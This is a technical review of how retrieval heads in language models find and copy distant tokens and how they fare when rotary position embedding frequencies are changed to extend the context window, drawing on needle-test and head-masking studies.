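# Retrieval heads and rotary position embeddings when the context window is extended

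## Attention heads, rotary positions and longer context windows

Retrieval heads are components of large language models that find a piece of text far back in the input and copy it to the output. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, uses rotations to tell a model where each token (a word or piece of a word) is in the text. Men, Xu and colleagues call it the de facto choice in many models in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024). A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Training on long texts is expensive, so developers often train on shorter ones and then extend the window by slowing down some of RoPE's rotations. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) that retrieval heads exist before this change. Afterwards, the heads have to find their targets using the altered rotations. How far back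 they can then reach depends largely on the arithmetic inside a single attention head.

### How a head finds a token and copies it

These models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and update that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains many attention heads. For every token, a head multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the key like an index entry. The value holds the content that the head passes on when a query matches the key.

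The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including that token. It divides each product by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a query or key, to get an attention score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

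If the matching key scores 6 and two other keys score 1, the match receives almost 99 percent of the weight, and the output is nearly equal to that token's value. Later matrices can convert this value into a higher probability for the same token, in which case the head has copied it. If 4,000 other keys score 1 instead of two, the match's share drops below 4 percent. A head therefore needs a much wider score margin to pick one token out of a long text than to pick one out of a sentence.

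The dot product between a query and a key doesn't depend on word order. If the earlier tokens changed places and their vectors stayed the same, each token's score would stay the same too. RoPE adds position information by rotating queries and keys according to their positions before the head compares them. It doesn't rotate the values, so it affects where a head attends but has no direct effect on the content the head copies.

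### One rotated pair, and then the full score

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from a requirement: the dot product should depend on the content of the two tokens and on the distance between them, and on nothing else about their positions. For a head with two coordinates, rotation is a solution. Picture the query and the key as arrows in a plane. Turn the query by its position times a fixed angle θ, and the key by its own position times θ. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and on the angle between them. Rotation does not change the lengths, and the angle between the arrows changes by θ times the difference of the two positions. If m is that difference, the pair contributes

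|q| · |k| · cos(mθ − φ)

where φ is the angle from the query to the key before any rotation. Moving both tokens 1,000 places down the text changes nothing, because m stays the same.

A real head has more coordinates; in the first LLaMA 7B model d is 128. RoPE divides them into d/2 rotary pairs, numbered i = 0 to d/2 − 1, and rotates each pair at its own frequency θ_i. The dot product simply adds up the pairs. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, write out the sum, which in the present notation is

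score(m) = Σ_i [ (q_{2i} k_{2i} + q_{2i+1} k_{2i+1}) cos(mθ_i) + (q_{2i} k_{2i+1} − q_{2i+1} k_{2i}) sin(mθ_i) ]

before the division by √d. The products in round brackets carry the content of the two tokens, and position enters only through m. Some models pair the coordinates differently: *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a paper of 2026 with that title, describes a version that joins each coordinate in the first half of the vector to its counterpart in the second half. That relabels the coordinates and leaves the sum as it is.

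### Base and wavelength

A single constant, the base b, fixes all the frequencies:

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

Su and colleagues set b to 10,000. Dividing a full circle by the frequency gives the wavelength, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, define as the number of tokens that a pair needs for one complete turn:

λ_i = 2π / θ_i = 2π · b^(2i/d)

For pair 0 the exponent is zero, so the wavelength is 2π, or about 6.3 tokens, whatever the base. For the slowest pair the base matters enormously. Men and colleagues list a base of 10,000 for Llama-2-7B and 500,000 for Llama-3-8B; with d = 128 the formula gives these values:

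| Pair i | Wavelength in tokens, b = 10,000 | Turns within 4,096 tokens, b = 10,000 | Wavelength in tokens, b = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 4,443 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | about 63,900 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | about 78,400 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | 0.075 | about 2.6 million |

Fast and slow pairs respond differently to distance. For a query and a key that point in the same direction, so that φ is zero, the cosine in pair 0 is −0.99 at a distance of three tokens and 0.96 at six. This pair is sensitive to a shift of a single token, but it cannot be used on its own to distinguish a near token from one many turns further away. In pair 63, with a base of 10,000, the cosine is still above 0.99 after 1,000 tokens, so small shifts barely change it and a good match stays good over a long stretch of text.

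### Angles that training never produced

Llama-2-7B has a training window of 4,096 tokens. As the table shows, pair 45 completes just over one turn within that window, and pair 46 completes less than one. The last 18 pairs (46 to 63), which hold 36 of the 128 coordinates, therefore never complete a turn during training. In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) also place the boundary after the first 92 coordinates, and they call it the critical dimension.

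The nine slowest pairs, 55 to 63, turn by less than 90 degrees over the 4,096 tokens used in training. Pair 63 turns by only 27 degrees, so a query and a key that point the same way in this pair produce only cosines between 0.89 and 1 during training. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, the rotation reaches 217 degrees and the cosine is −0.80, so a contribution that always raised the attention score in training now lowers it. Fast pairs avoid this problem because they pass through every angle many times during training, but the combination of all 64 angles at a new distance has still not occurred in training.

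A larger base does not by itself let more dimension pairs complete a full rotation within the context window. In a head of the same size with a base of 500,000 and the 8,192-token window of Llama-3-8B, 29 pairs (35 to 63) do not complete one, compared with 18 in the earlier example.

Unfamiliar angles can upset the scores because each score is a sum of many waves, and waves that nearly cancel inside the training window need not cancel outside it. Su and colleagues had derived an upper bound on the score that shrinks with distance, which suggests that distant tokens should matter less, but Chen and colleagues argue that the bound is too loose to guarantee this. As an illustration, they fitted such a sum to random points within 2,048 tokens. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. Since softmax is exponential, a single score of that size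 takes practically all the weight. Because the coefficients were invented, the example shows only that such large scores are possible. Liu and colleagues examined a real model, fine-tuned with various larger bases, and found that scores from the first 92 coordinates stayed fairly stable at all distances while scores from the last 36 varied a great deal.

The damage also affects nearby text. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a window of 2,048 tokens fails on a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. The model was trained on distances of 100 tokens, but softmax computes the weights for all the keys together, so keys more than 2,048 tokens away can distort the weights for the near ones.

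### Two steps in extending a window

Context extension combines two operations. The first changes the rotary frequencies so that the angles at long distances resemble those used in training. Methods differ in which pairs of dimensions they slow down and by how much, but most use a scale factor s, the new length divided by the old, which is 8 for an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The second operation is continued pretraining on longer texts, which adapts the model's weights to the new frequencies.

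Chen and colleagues tested the operations separately and together on LLaMA 7B, whose original window is 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction in which lower is better. On books, the unchanged model scored 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096. Changing the frequencies without any training gave a score below 20 at 8,192 tokens, which is still poor but a large improvement. Training for 10,000 steps with the old frequencies gave 7.69 at that length. Combining both operations, with only 1,000 steps of training, gave 6.95.

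The new frequencies produce much of the improvement immediately, and further training produces most of the rest. A comparison between two extension methods therefore means little unless both models had the same amount and length of further training.

### Needle tests and perplexity

Perplexity is the older of the two usual measures of success. The model reads a text, and at each point it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens the definition is

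perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token) )

A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity usually falls when a model is given more of the preceding text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that many studies report this drop and that it suggests a better grasp of the whole document.

In the needle test, the tester hides a short fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only this fact answers. One needle that Wu and colleagues used was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They checked that their models could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the input. Testers repeat the trial at many text lengths and needle depths to map where retrieval works. The test is narrow because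 it rewards literal copying, but it suits the study of retrieval heads, which copy in this way.

A model can do well on perplexity and still fail the needle test because perplexity is an average, and most tokens are predictable from the sentences just before them. In a text of 32,768 tokens, only ten might depend on something far back. If the model gives each of those ten a probability of one in a thousand when it should have been certain, it has missed every distant fact in the text, but its perplexity rises only from 7.00 to about 7.01.

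A model can have low perplexity on long texts without being able to use the whole context. The LLaMA model that Chen and colleagues trained without changing its frequencies had a perplexity of 7.69 at 8,192 tokens, but its effective context window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which has a short context window, has perplexity comparable to that of models built for long inputs. When Zhong, Zhang and colleagues extended Llama-2-7B in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024), one method kept perplexity low up to 128,000 tokens, but the model failed needle-in-a-haystack tests more often as the texts grew longer.

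However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which perplexity did correlate with needle results and other long-text scores. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a single model, Llama-2-7B, with several extension methods. Perplexity may mislead mainly when the models compared are different to begin with, but it also misled when Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a rotary base of 500, which lets every pair of dimensions complete its turn within the training window. Perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, yet the model could not retrieve a fact from a text of 1,000 tokens. Very high perplexity reliably indicates that something has broken, but perplexity can't confirm that retrieval works.

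### Induction heads and retrieval heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a related kind of head before retrieval heads were named. It defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to that B and makes B more likely as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head promotes "sat". A retrieval head also attends to a token in the input and copies it, but Wu and colleagues identify it by its part in answering a question about the text, and the question need not repeat a sequence from the text. The two kinds may well overlap, because once a model has written the first words of a needle, an induction head could copy the rest.

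## Retrieval heads before and after context extension

According to Wu and colleagues, pretraining on short texts already produces the heads that find needles in long ones, and a model keeps using the same heads after its context window is extended. To check this, they determine whether each of the thousand or so heads in a model retrieves, based on where it attends while the model answers a needle question.

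### Scoring a head

In each needle test the model answers by greedy decoding, which means that it always writes the token it considers most probable. For every token of the answer, the detector finds the position where each head has placed its largest attention weight (the argmax). The head has copied the token if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model is writing occurs in the needle.
2. The head's largest weight falls on a position inside the needle, and that position holds the same token.

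The retrieval score for one test is then

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / tokens in the needle

The needle "Eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. In this example, the model repeats the whole needle correctly. While it writes "sandwich", "in", "Dolores" and "Park", one head's largest attention weight falls on the same word in the needle. During the other six words, that weight falls on the first token of the input. The head has copied four of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.4.

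Wu and colleagues prepared three combinations of question, needle and surrounding text. They ran each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 needle depths, for about 600 tests per model. A head's final score is its average over all the tests, and they call the head a retrieval head if that average exceeds 0.1. If the head in the example scored 0.4 in 200 tests and zero in the other 400, its average would be 0.13 and it would count as a retrieval head. The choice of needles seems to matter little. On Mistral 7B, going from 10 needles to 100 did not change which heads Wu and colleagues detected.

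The argmax rule is crude because it checks only which token gets the most weight, not how much it gets. A head that gives 40 percent of its weight to the right token and 41 percent to the first token of the text gets no credit, while a head that gives 3 percent to the right token and less to every other token gets full credit. The rule also ignores what the head passes on, so a high score doesn't prove that the head affects the answer, and it doesn't distinguish an induction head from a head that responds to the question. If the model answers with unrelated words, all its heads score at or near zero regardless of where they attend, because the first condition depends on the token the model is writing.

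An average of 0.1 is ambiguous too, because a head can reach it by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every test or the entire needle in one test out of ten. To tell these cases apart, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token.

### Few heads, and a few that are always active

Wu and colleagues applied the rule to models from four families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). The models had 6 to 34 billion parameters, apart from one larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Between 45 and 73 percent of the heads scored zero, another 25 to 52 percent scored above zero but below 0.1, and only 3 to 6 percent passed the threshold. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 3 to 6 percent is about 31 to 61 heads. Only 0.1 to 0.8 percent of heads scored above 0.5 in the version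 of the paper published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B with a longer context window, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test. The strongest was head 19 in layer 16. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads. The weaker ones responded to only parts of the needle, for example "eating a sandwich" but not "in Dolores Park".

Because the score measures attention and not effect, the causal evidence comes from masking heads. When Wu and colleagues set the output of the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-80K to zero, needle accuracy fell to 63.6 percent, compared with 94.7 percent when they masked 20 random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought the needle score below 50 in all three models they tested this way. Masking also affected answers to questions about recent news articles. The score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2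 fell by 9.2 percent with 50 retrieval heads masked and by 23.1 percent with 100, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, masking had little effect when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The damage therefore seems fairly specific to tasks where the model has to look something up in its input.

The model's errors correspond to what its retrieval heads attend to. When the model leaves out part of the needle, the heads have missed those words. When it repeats the wrong passage, they are active but attend to that passage. When it invents an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge, they mostly attend to the first token of the input. Researchers call this token an attention sink because softmax weights must add up to one, and heads without a good match tend to put their weight there. When a retrieval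 head's matching score drops, its attention may therefore return to the first token rather than shift to a wrong sentence.

### How the 80K model came about

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe how they made Llama-2-7B-80K. Two of them, Yao Fu and Hao Peng, also worked on the retrieval-head paper. The team continued pretraining the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5 billion tokens and changed RoPE's base. They don't state the new value of RoPE's base, so readers can't work out from the paper alone which frequencies the heads had to use afterwards.

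The text came from SlimPajama, an open reproduction of the data behind the first LLaMA models. Web pages make up 82 percent of it, and the rest is code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and pages from a question-and-answer site. Fu and colleagues kept these proportions, but within each source they raised the share of texts longer than about 4,000 tokens from roughly 30 to 70 percent. They packed the text into chunks of 80,000 tokens, regardless of document boundaries. The learning rate was a constant 2 × 10⁻⁵, and each batch held 4 million tokens. They report 2,000 updates, although 5 billion tokens divided by 4 million per batch gives 1,250. The run took about five days on eight A100 GPUs.

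After training on 500 million tokens, or about 125 updates at that batch size, the model already retrieved fairly well anywhere within 80,000 tokens. After 5 billion, it also retrieved well between 80,000 and 128,000 tokens, a range it had never trained on, but it began to lose this extra range at 10 billion. The training text contained no needle-retrieval tasks, so Fu and colleagues suggest that the base model already had most of the ability and that the extra training merely extended it.

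The model is unlikely to have learned retrieval from nothing in so few updates, but the training text mattered a great deal. Training on the same mixture without the additional long documents gave nearly the same loss on held-out text but much worse retrieval. The model therefore had to learn something, though we cannot tell from a needle score whether its original retrieval heads improved or other heads began to do retrieval.

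### What a correlation of 0.84 leaves open

Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores head by head across models. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its 80K-context version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model apparently derived from it. The correlation between models of different families was between −0.02 and 0.04.

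Only the Llama pair involves a longer window. The study includes other extended models, such as Yi-6B-200K, but not in the correlations. The claim that the heads persist through context extension therefore rests on one pair of models and a mild form of extension, with little training on familiar kinds of text.

The near-zero values between families are less informative than they seem, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads together with their matrices would not change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect head 19 in one model to do the same job as head 19 in a separately trained one, even if both models contain equally good retrieval heads. The low values do show that a correlation of 0.84 is far from chance.

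A high correlation between retrieval scores before and after extension doesn't show how many retrieval heads stayed the same, because so many heads score zero that a few large scores can determine almost all of the correlation. For example, a model might have 1,024 heads, of which 12 score 0.8, 28 score 0.2 and the rest score zero. If the 12 strong heads are unchanged after extension but the scores of 0.2 move to 28 different heads, only 12 of the 40 retrieval heads are the same, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.87.

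Wu and colleagues call their measure a Spearman correlation in one sentence and a Pearson correlation in the next. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of scores, and it has the opposite weakness. If the same 700 heads score zero in both models and extension shuffles the ranks of the other 324 at random, the Spearman correlation is 0.95, because the 700 heads are tied at the bottom both times. The reported value of 0.84 may therefore mean that the strongest heads stayed strong, if it is a Pearson correlation, or mainly that the heads scoring zero continued to do so, if it is a Spearman correlation. Wu and colleagues don't report how many heads passed the threshold both before and after extension, which would help establish whether they are "the same set" of heads.

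### A 4K model and tests of up to 50,000 tokens

Another gap is that the detection tests ran from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while the base model, Llama-2-7B, has a window of 4,096. If the 20 lengths were evenly spaced, only two of them, 1,000 and about 3,600 tokens, would fit. An unmodified model produces mostly nonsense well beyond its window, and no head can score when the answer contains no words from the needle. Even a head that copied perfectly at the two short lengths would average only 2/20, or 0.1, if it scored zero at the others. That would not exceed the threshold, so the base model would appear to have no retrieval heads.

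Since Wu and colleagues report that the base model has retrieval heads, they probably tested it differently. They may have used only short texts, or adjusted the model's rotary frequencies for the test. They describe one procedure for all models and mention no exception, so it is unclear what they did, and this affects what the correlation means. If they used short texts, it would mean that the heads that copy over short distances in the base model are the ones that copy over long distances after extension. If they adjusted the frequencies, it would mean that these heads keep working when the frequencies change, before any further training. The second finding would be much more informative about how the altered rotations affect heads.

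### A longer run at Tencent

The closest replication is by Liang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. They used the company's Hunyuan-A13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million, and trained it on 200 billion tokens, forty times as many as Fu and colleagues used. They scored every head before this training and at five points during it.

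They kept the threshold of 0.1 but changed the test by putting the correct answer in the input after the question and recording where the heads attended as the model processed it. A head could therefore score even if the model would have answered wrongly on its own, which removes one reason why a model might seem to have fewer retrieval heads before extension.

Liang and colleagues then compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at neighbouring points:

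| Stretch of training, in tokens | Heads shared by the two top-30 lists | Spearman correlation over all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random selections of 30 heads out of 1,024 would share about one head, so an overlap of 24 is large. This is much better evidence than a single correlation. The table doesn't compare the first list with the last one, but at least 17 of the original 30 heads must be on both. That is how many would remain if every head that dropped out had been on the original list and none had returned.

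Six of the 30 heads changed during the first 20 billion tokens, as many as in any three later stretches combined. Liang and colleagues call this a minor shift. The model had to adapt to the new base during this stretch, but the new texts arrived at the same time, and without a run that changes only one of the two, nobody can say which displaced the six heads. The extension was also modest, since the window only doubled. Liang and colleagues leave windows beyond 256,000 tokens and different bases for later work.

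The average score of the original retrieval heads rose during training, and more heads passed the threshold. Part of this happened after scores on the ordinary needle test had stopped improving. The needle score was close to its ceiling after 20 billion tokens and remained at 100 percent from 50 billion on, but the model's perplexity on the answer tokens kept falling until about 150 billion. Extension seems to strengthen a set of retrieval heads that mostly exists already, and to add to it.

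Liang and colleagues also propose using retrieval scores to monitor training, since they take little compute. The average score correlated at 0.90 with later results on question-answering tasks from RULER, a suite of long-context tests. However, that correlation uses only six points from one run, and two quantities that both rise with training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

### Small models and a 64-fold extension

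Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, supply the count that is missing for the Llama pair. Their main interest is in how wide a head should be. They trained models with 600 million parameters from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens and then extended the window to 262,144 with 8 billion more tokens. They applied the 0.1 threshold before and after, and matched the heads by layer and number. The figures are averages over three training runs for each width:

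| Coordinates per query or key | Retrieval heads before extension | Retrieval heads after | Present both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Almost all retrieval heads remained retrieval heads when the context window grew by a factor of 64. New ones also appeared, and the model with the narrowest heads gained the most. The counts are small because three quarters of the layers in these models attend only to the last 512 tokens, and Tokui and colleagues scored only the heads in the remaining layers. The model with the narrowest heads has 96 heads in those layers.

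To test the model before extension, they rescaled its attention scores at test time and left its parameters unchanged. Some adjustment of this sort is reasonable because a match needs a wider score margin in a longer text, but it means that the results in the "before" column come from a slightly altered model.

The main limitation for the present question is that these models keep the same rotation frequencies during extension. They rotate only 64 coordinates of each full-attention head, with a fixed base of just 100. The slowest pair therefore has a wavelength of about 540 tokens and completes more than seven turns within the original 4,096. Even at a distance of 200,000 tokens, each pair, taken individually, has an angle that training already covered. The experiment shows that retrieval heads survive a large extension when the frequencies stay fixed, but it doesn't test the usual extension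 methods, which change them.

Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context training with all the attention matrices frozen, so that only the rest of the model could learn. In the models with 512 coordinates per head, the average RULER score still rose by 7.35 points over the rescaled short-context model, and training the attention matrices as well added only another 2.32 points. With 128 coordinates per head, the frozen version gained nothing. A head that keeps the same position and weights can evidently still behave differently, and become more useful, because the vectors it receives have changed.

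### Head counts in models with different bases

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, asks whether a large base keeps retrieval heads from forming in the first place. Bayram's needle is a sentence with a random five-character passphrase, hidden in texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The detector is simpler than the original. It checks only whether a head's largest weight falls somewhere on the needle at the moment when the answer begins, and it applies the same threshold of 0.1. Three runs with different random samples gave these counts:

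| Model | Base | Heads in total | Retrieval heads in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 1,024 | 42, 36, 33 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 1,024 | 47, 49, 50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 1,024 | 87, 81, 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 784 | 59, 58, 63 |

LLaMA-2 has the smallest base and the fewest retrieval heads, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, that a larger base prevents retrieval heads. The table supports little beyond that. In the first run, the two models with a base of 500,000 differ by 40 heads, while the two LLaMA models, whose bases differ by a factor of 50, differ by 5. The four models also differ in training data, tokenizer and attention design, and any of these could affect the count more than the base does.

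Bayram acknowledges this and calls the result directional, but later writes that the number of heads rises with the base. It doesn't consistently rise, since Qwen2.5 has the largest base but fewer retrieval heads than OLMo-2, both in number and as a share of all heads (7.5 against 8.5 percent). Comparing four separately trained models also can't show what happens inside one model when its base changes.

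The masking results are firmer, since each model is compared with itself. Before masking groups of rotary frequencies within retrieval heads, Bayram masked whole heads in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Masking the 87 detected heads in OLMo-2 lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5 lowered it from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads made no difference in either model. An answer counts as correct only if all five characters match, so a partial loss of copying may look like a total one. Even so, the contrast with random heads is clear and confirms the causal claim of Wu and colleagues in models they had not tested.

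Qwen2.5 still answers more than half of the questions, which suggests that the detector missed some of the heads that matter. A comparison with another detector supports this. Bayram supplied the correct answer, much as Liang and colleagues did, and measured how strongly each head attended from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The overlap between the two detectors' lists of heads was 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list. With 59 heads on each list, an overlap of 0.22 means about 21 heads are on both.

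So two sensible definitions of a retrieval head can disagree about most of the heads in a model. Results are far more consistent under a single definition. When Bayram ran the simpler detector on OLMo-2 at two levels of numerical precision, it found 91 heads in total, 86 of them at both levels. A comparison before and after extension therefore needs the same detector and test conditions both times, which is why the missing details about the Llama-2 base model matter. Because definitions and test conditions vary, "retrieval head" also doesn't refer to quite the same heads from one study to the next, even when the studies use the same threshold.

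### A jump during pretraining that does not add up

Bayram ran the detector on 45 publicly released checkpoints from OLMo-2's pretraining, covering 84 billion to about 3.9 trillion training tokens. The number of retrieval heads it detected stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose steeply and settled between 300 and 449. From this, Bayram concludes in the preprint that retrieval heads are absent at the start and form suddenly and late.

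The finished model, however, has 81 to 95 retrieval heads, depending on the run. Bayram doesn't explain why that is so far below the plateau. The preprint has a table listing the settings behind its head counts, but the table omits the checkpoint study. The known effects of these settings are too small to explain a gap of more than 200 heads. Changes in text length and random sample moved the count for OLMo-2 by about 14.

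All 45 checkpoints come from what the developers call stage 1, so further training before release might explain the lower count in the finished model. But most of the retrieval heads would then have disappeared within a short final phase, a much larger change than any of the extension studies found, and one would expect the preprint to mention it. A change in the test conditions between checkpoints is at least as plausible. In the middle of the plateau, at training step 700,000, the count drops to 112 and then recovers. Bayram treats this as a passing dip, but 112 is close to the level before the jump and not far from that of the finished model, as one would expect if some checkpoints had been given a different version of the test.

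The detector already finds about 100 retrieval heads at the earliest checkpoint, so even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show the count rising from zero. Rerunning the late checkpoints and the finished model under identical settings would show whether the plateau is real. For now, the jump is poor evidence about when retrieval heads form.

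## Which rotary frequencies retrieval heads depend on

Masking a whole head shows whether a model needs it, but not which coordinates the head uses to locate the target. An attention score is a sum over rotary pairs, so researchers can also zero only a few pairs inside a head. In these tests, retrieval consistently depends on the slow pairs. The reason is less clear, but it matters for context extension because most extension methods change the slow pairs more than the fast ones.

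### Fast pairs suit fixed distances

A retrieval head has to give the matching token a high score whether it is 50 tokens back or 4,000. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, argue that fast pairs can't help with this. For a query and a key that point the same way in a pair, the average of cos(mθ) over all distances from 0 to L is about

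sin(Lθ) / (Lθ)

With a base of 10,000 and L = 4,096, the average is 0.96 in pair 63 and 0.67 in pair 55. It is within 0.03 of zero in pair 32 and all faster pairs. A fast pair raises the match's score at some distances and lowers it at others, so on average it adds only noise. A different starting angle φ only changes the distances at which the pair helps.

The same sensitivity is useful when the target is always at the same distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend to the previous token whatever it is, relying mostly on the fastest pairs. They also proved that a head without rotation cannot do this, because in a text that repeats a single token, all the keys would be identical and the head could not distinguish the previous one. Another head attends to the previous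 token if it is an apostrophe, using fast pairs, and otherwise attends to the first token of the text, apparently using a slow pair.

A pair can't contribute more than |q| · |k| to the attention score, so Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair in Gemma 7B, using ten Shakespeare quotations. Slow pairs had the largest values at every layer, and fast pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers.

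Such a length is only an upper limit on what a pair contributes. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, computed the actual contributions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each sampled query and key, they recorded the five pairs that added most to the score. Slow pairs dominated in most heads, and the pattern hardly changed in versions of the models whose windows had been extended to 64,000 tokens with YaRN. These results are for attention heads in general, of which retrieval heads are only a few percent.

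### One artificial head and three real models

Chiang and Yogatama first tested their argument on a single attention head outside a language model. The head learned a set of queries, keys and values so that each query would retrieve its own value from a random selection. They trained it once with RoPE on the keys and once without. With RoPE, the coordinates that rotated fastest ended up with small magnitudes. Removing them barely changed the loss, while removing the slowest coordinates raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE. Since the two runs differed only in the use of RoPE, the rotation must have caused the head to make little use of the fast coordinates.

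They then turned to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model read 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. As retrieval heads they counted those whose question and answer tokens gave more than half of their attention to the instruction and the documents. This definition is looser than that of Wu and colleagues because a head can pass without copying anything. Within these heads they masked the fastest or the slowest of the 128 coordinates. Accuracy, in percent, is an average over three positions of the document with the answer (first, tenth and last):

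| Model | Nothing masked | Fastest 16 | Fastest 32 | Slowest 16 | Slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.09 | 54.95 | 53.39 | 27.70 | 15.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.66 | 56.86 | 56.90 | 46.15 | 36.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.72 | 61.31 | 56.53 | 19.91 | 0.58 |

The models still work without the fastest-rotating quarter of the coordinates in their retrieval heads, but Qwen2.5 can answer almost no questions once the slowest-rotating quarter is removed.

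In Llama-3.1, the effect of masking depended on the distance between the answer and the question. Masking the slowest 16 coordinates lowered accuracy from 60.49 to 13.82 percent when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly, from 48.59 to 51.98 percent, when the answer was in the last, right before the question. OLMo-2 showed a weaker version of this pattern. Chiang and Yogatama infer that slow coordinates matter most over long distances. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit this explanation, since its accuracy fell to about 20 percent wherever the answer was. Its heads seem to depend on the slow coordinates to match text at any distance. In the other two models, heads that specialise in nearby text may have found the last document on their own.

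The experiment has no control with random coordinates and none with other heads, so one can't tell how much of the loss is specific to retrieval heads.

### Bayram's controls

Bayram added both controls, using needle questions at 4,096 tokens. These models store the two members of a rotary pair 64 places apart, so Bayram sorted the coordinates by their actual frequency before choosing which to zero. Zeroing 16 coordinates in a single head never changed an answer, so the main test simultaneously altered the 30 highest-scoring of roughly 84 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B.

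Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in all 30 heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.885. Two repetitions with other random samples gave 0.860 and 0.910. Zeroing the 16 fastest, or 16 random ones, left it at 1.00. The loss grew steeply with the number of slow coordinates:

| Coordinates zeroed per head | Recall, slowest zeroed | Recall, random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
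| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

A random set of 32 of the 128 coordinates includes, on average, eight of the slowest 32, and a random set of 64 includes sixteen, which may be why recall falls so far in the last row. Zeroing the fastest 32 or 64 would be a cleaner comparison. Chiang and Yogatama zeroed the fastest 32 in OLMo-2 and found no loss, though on a different task.

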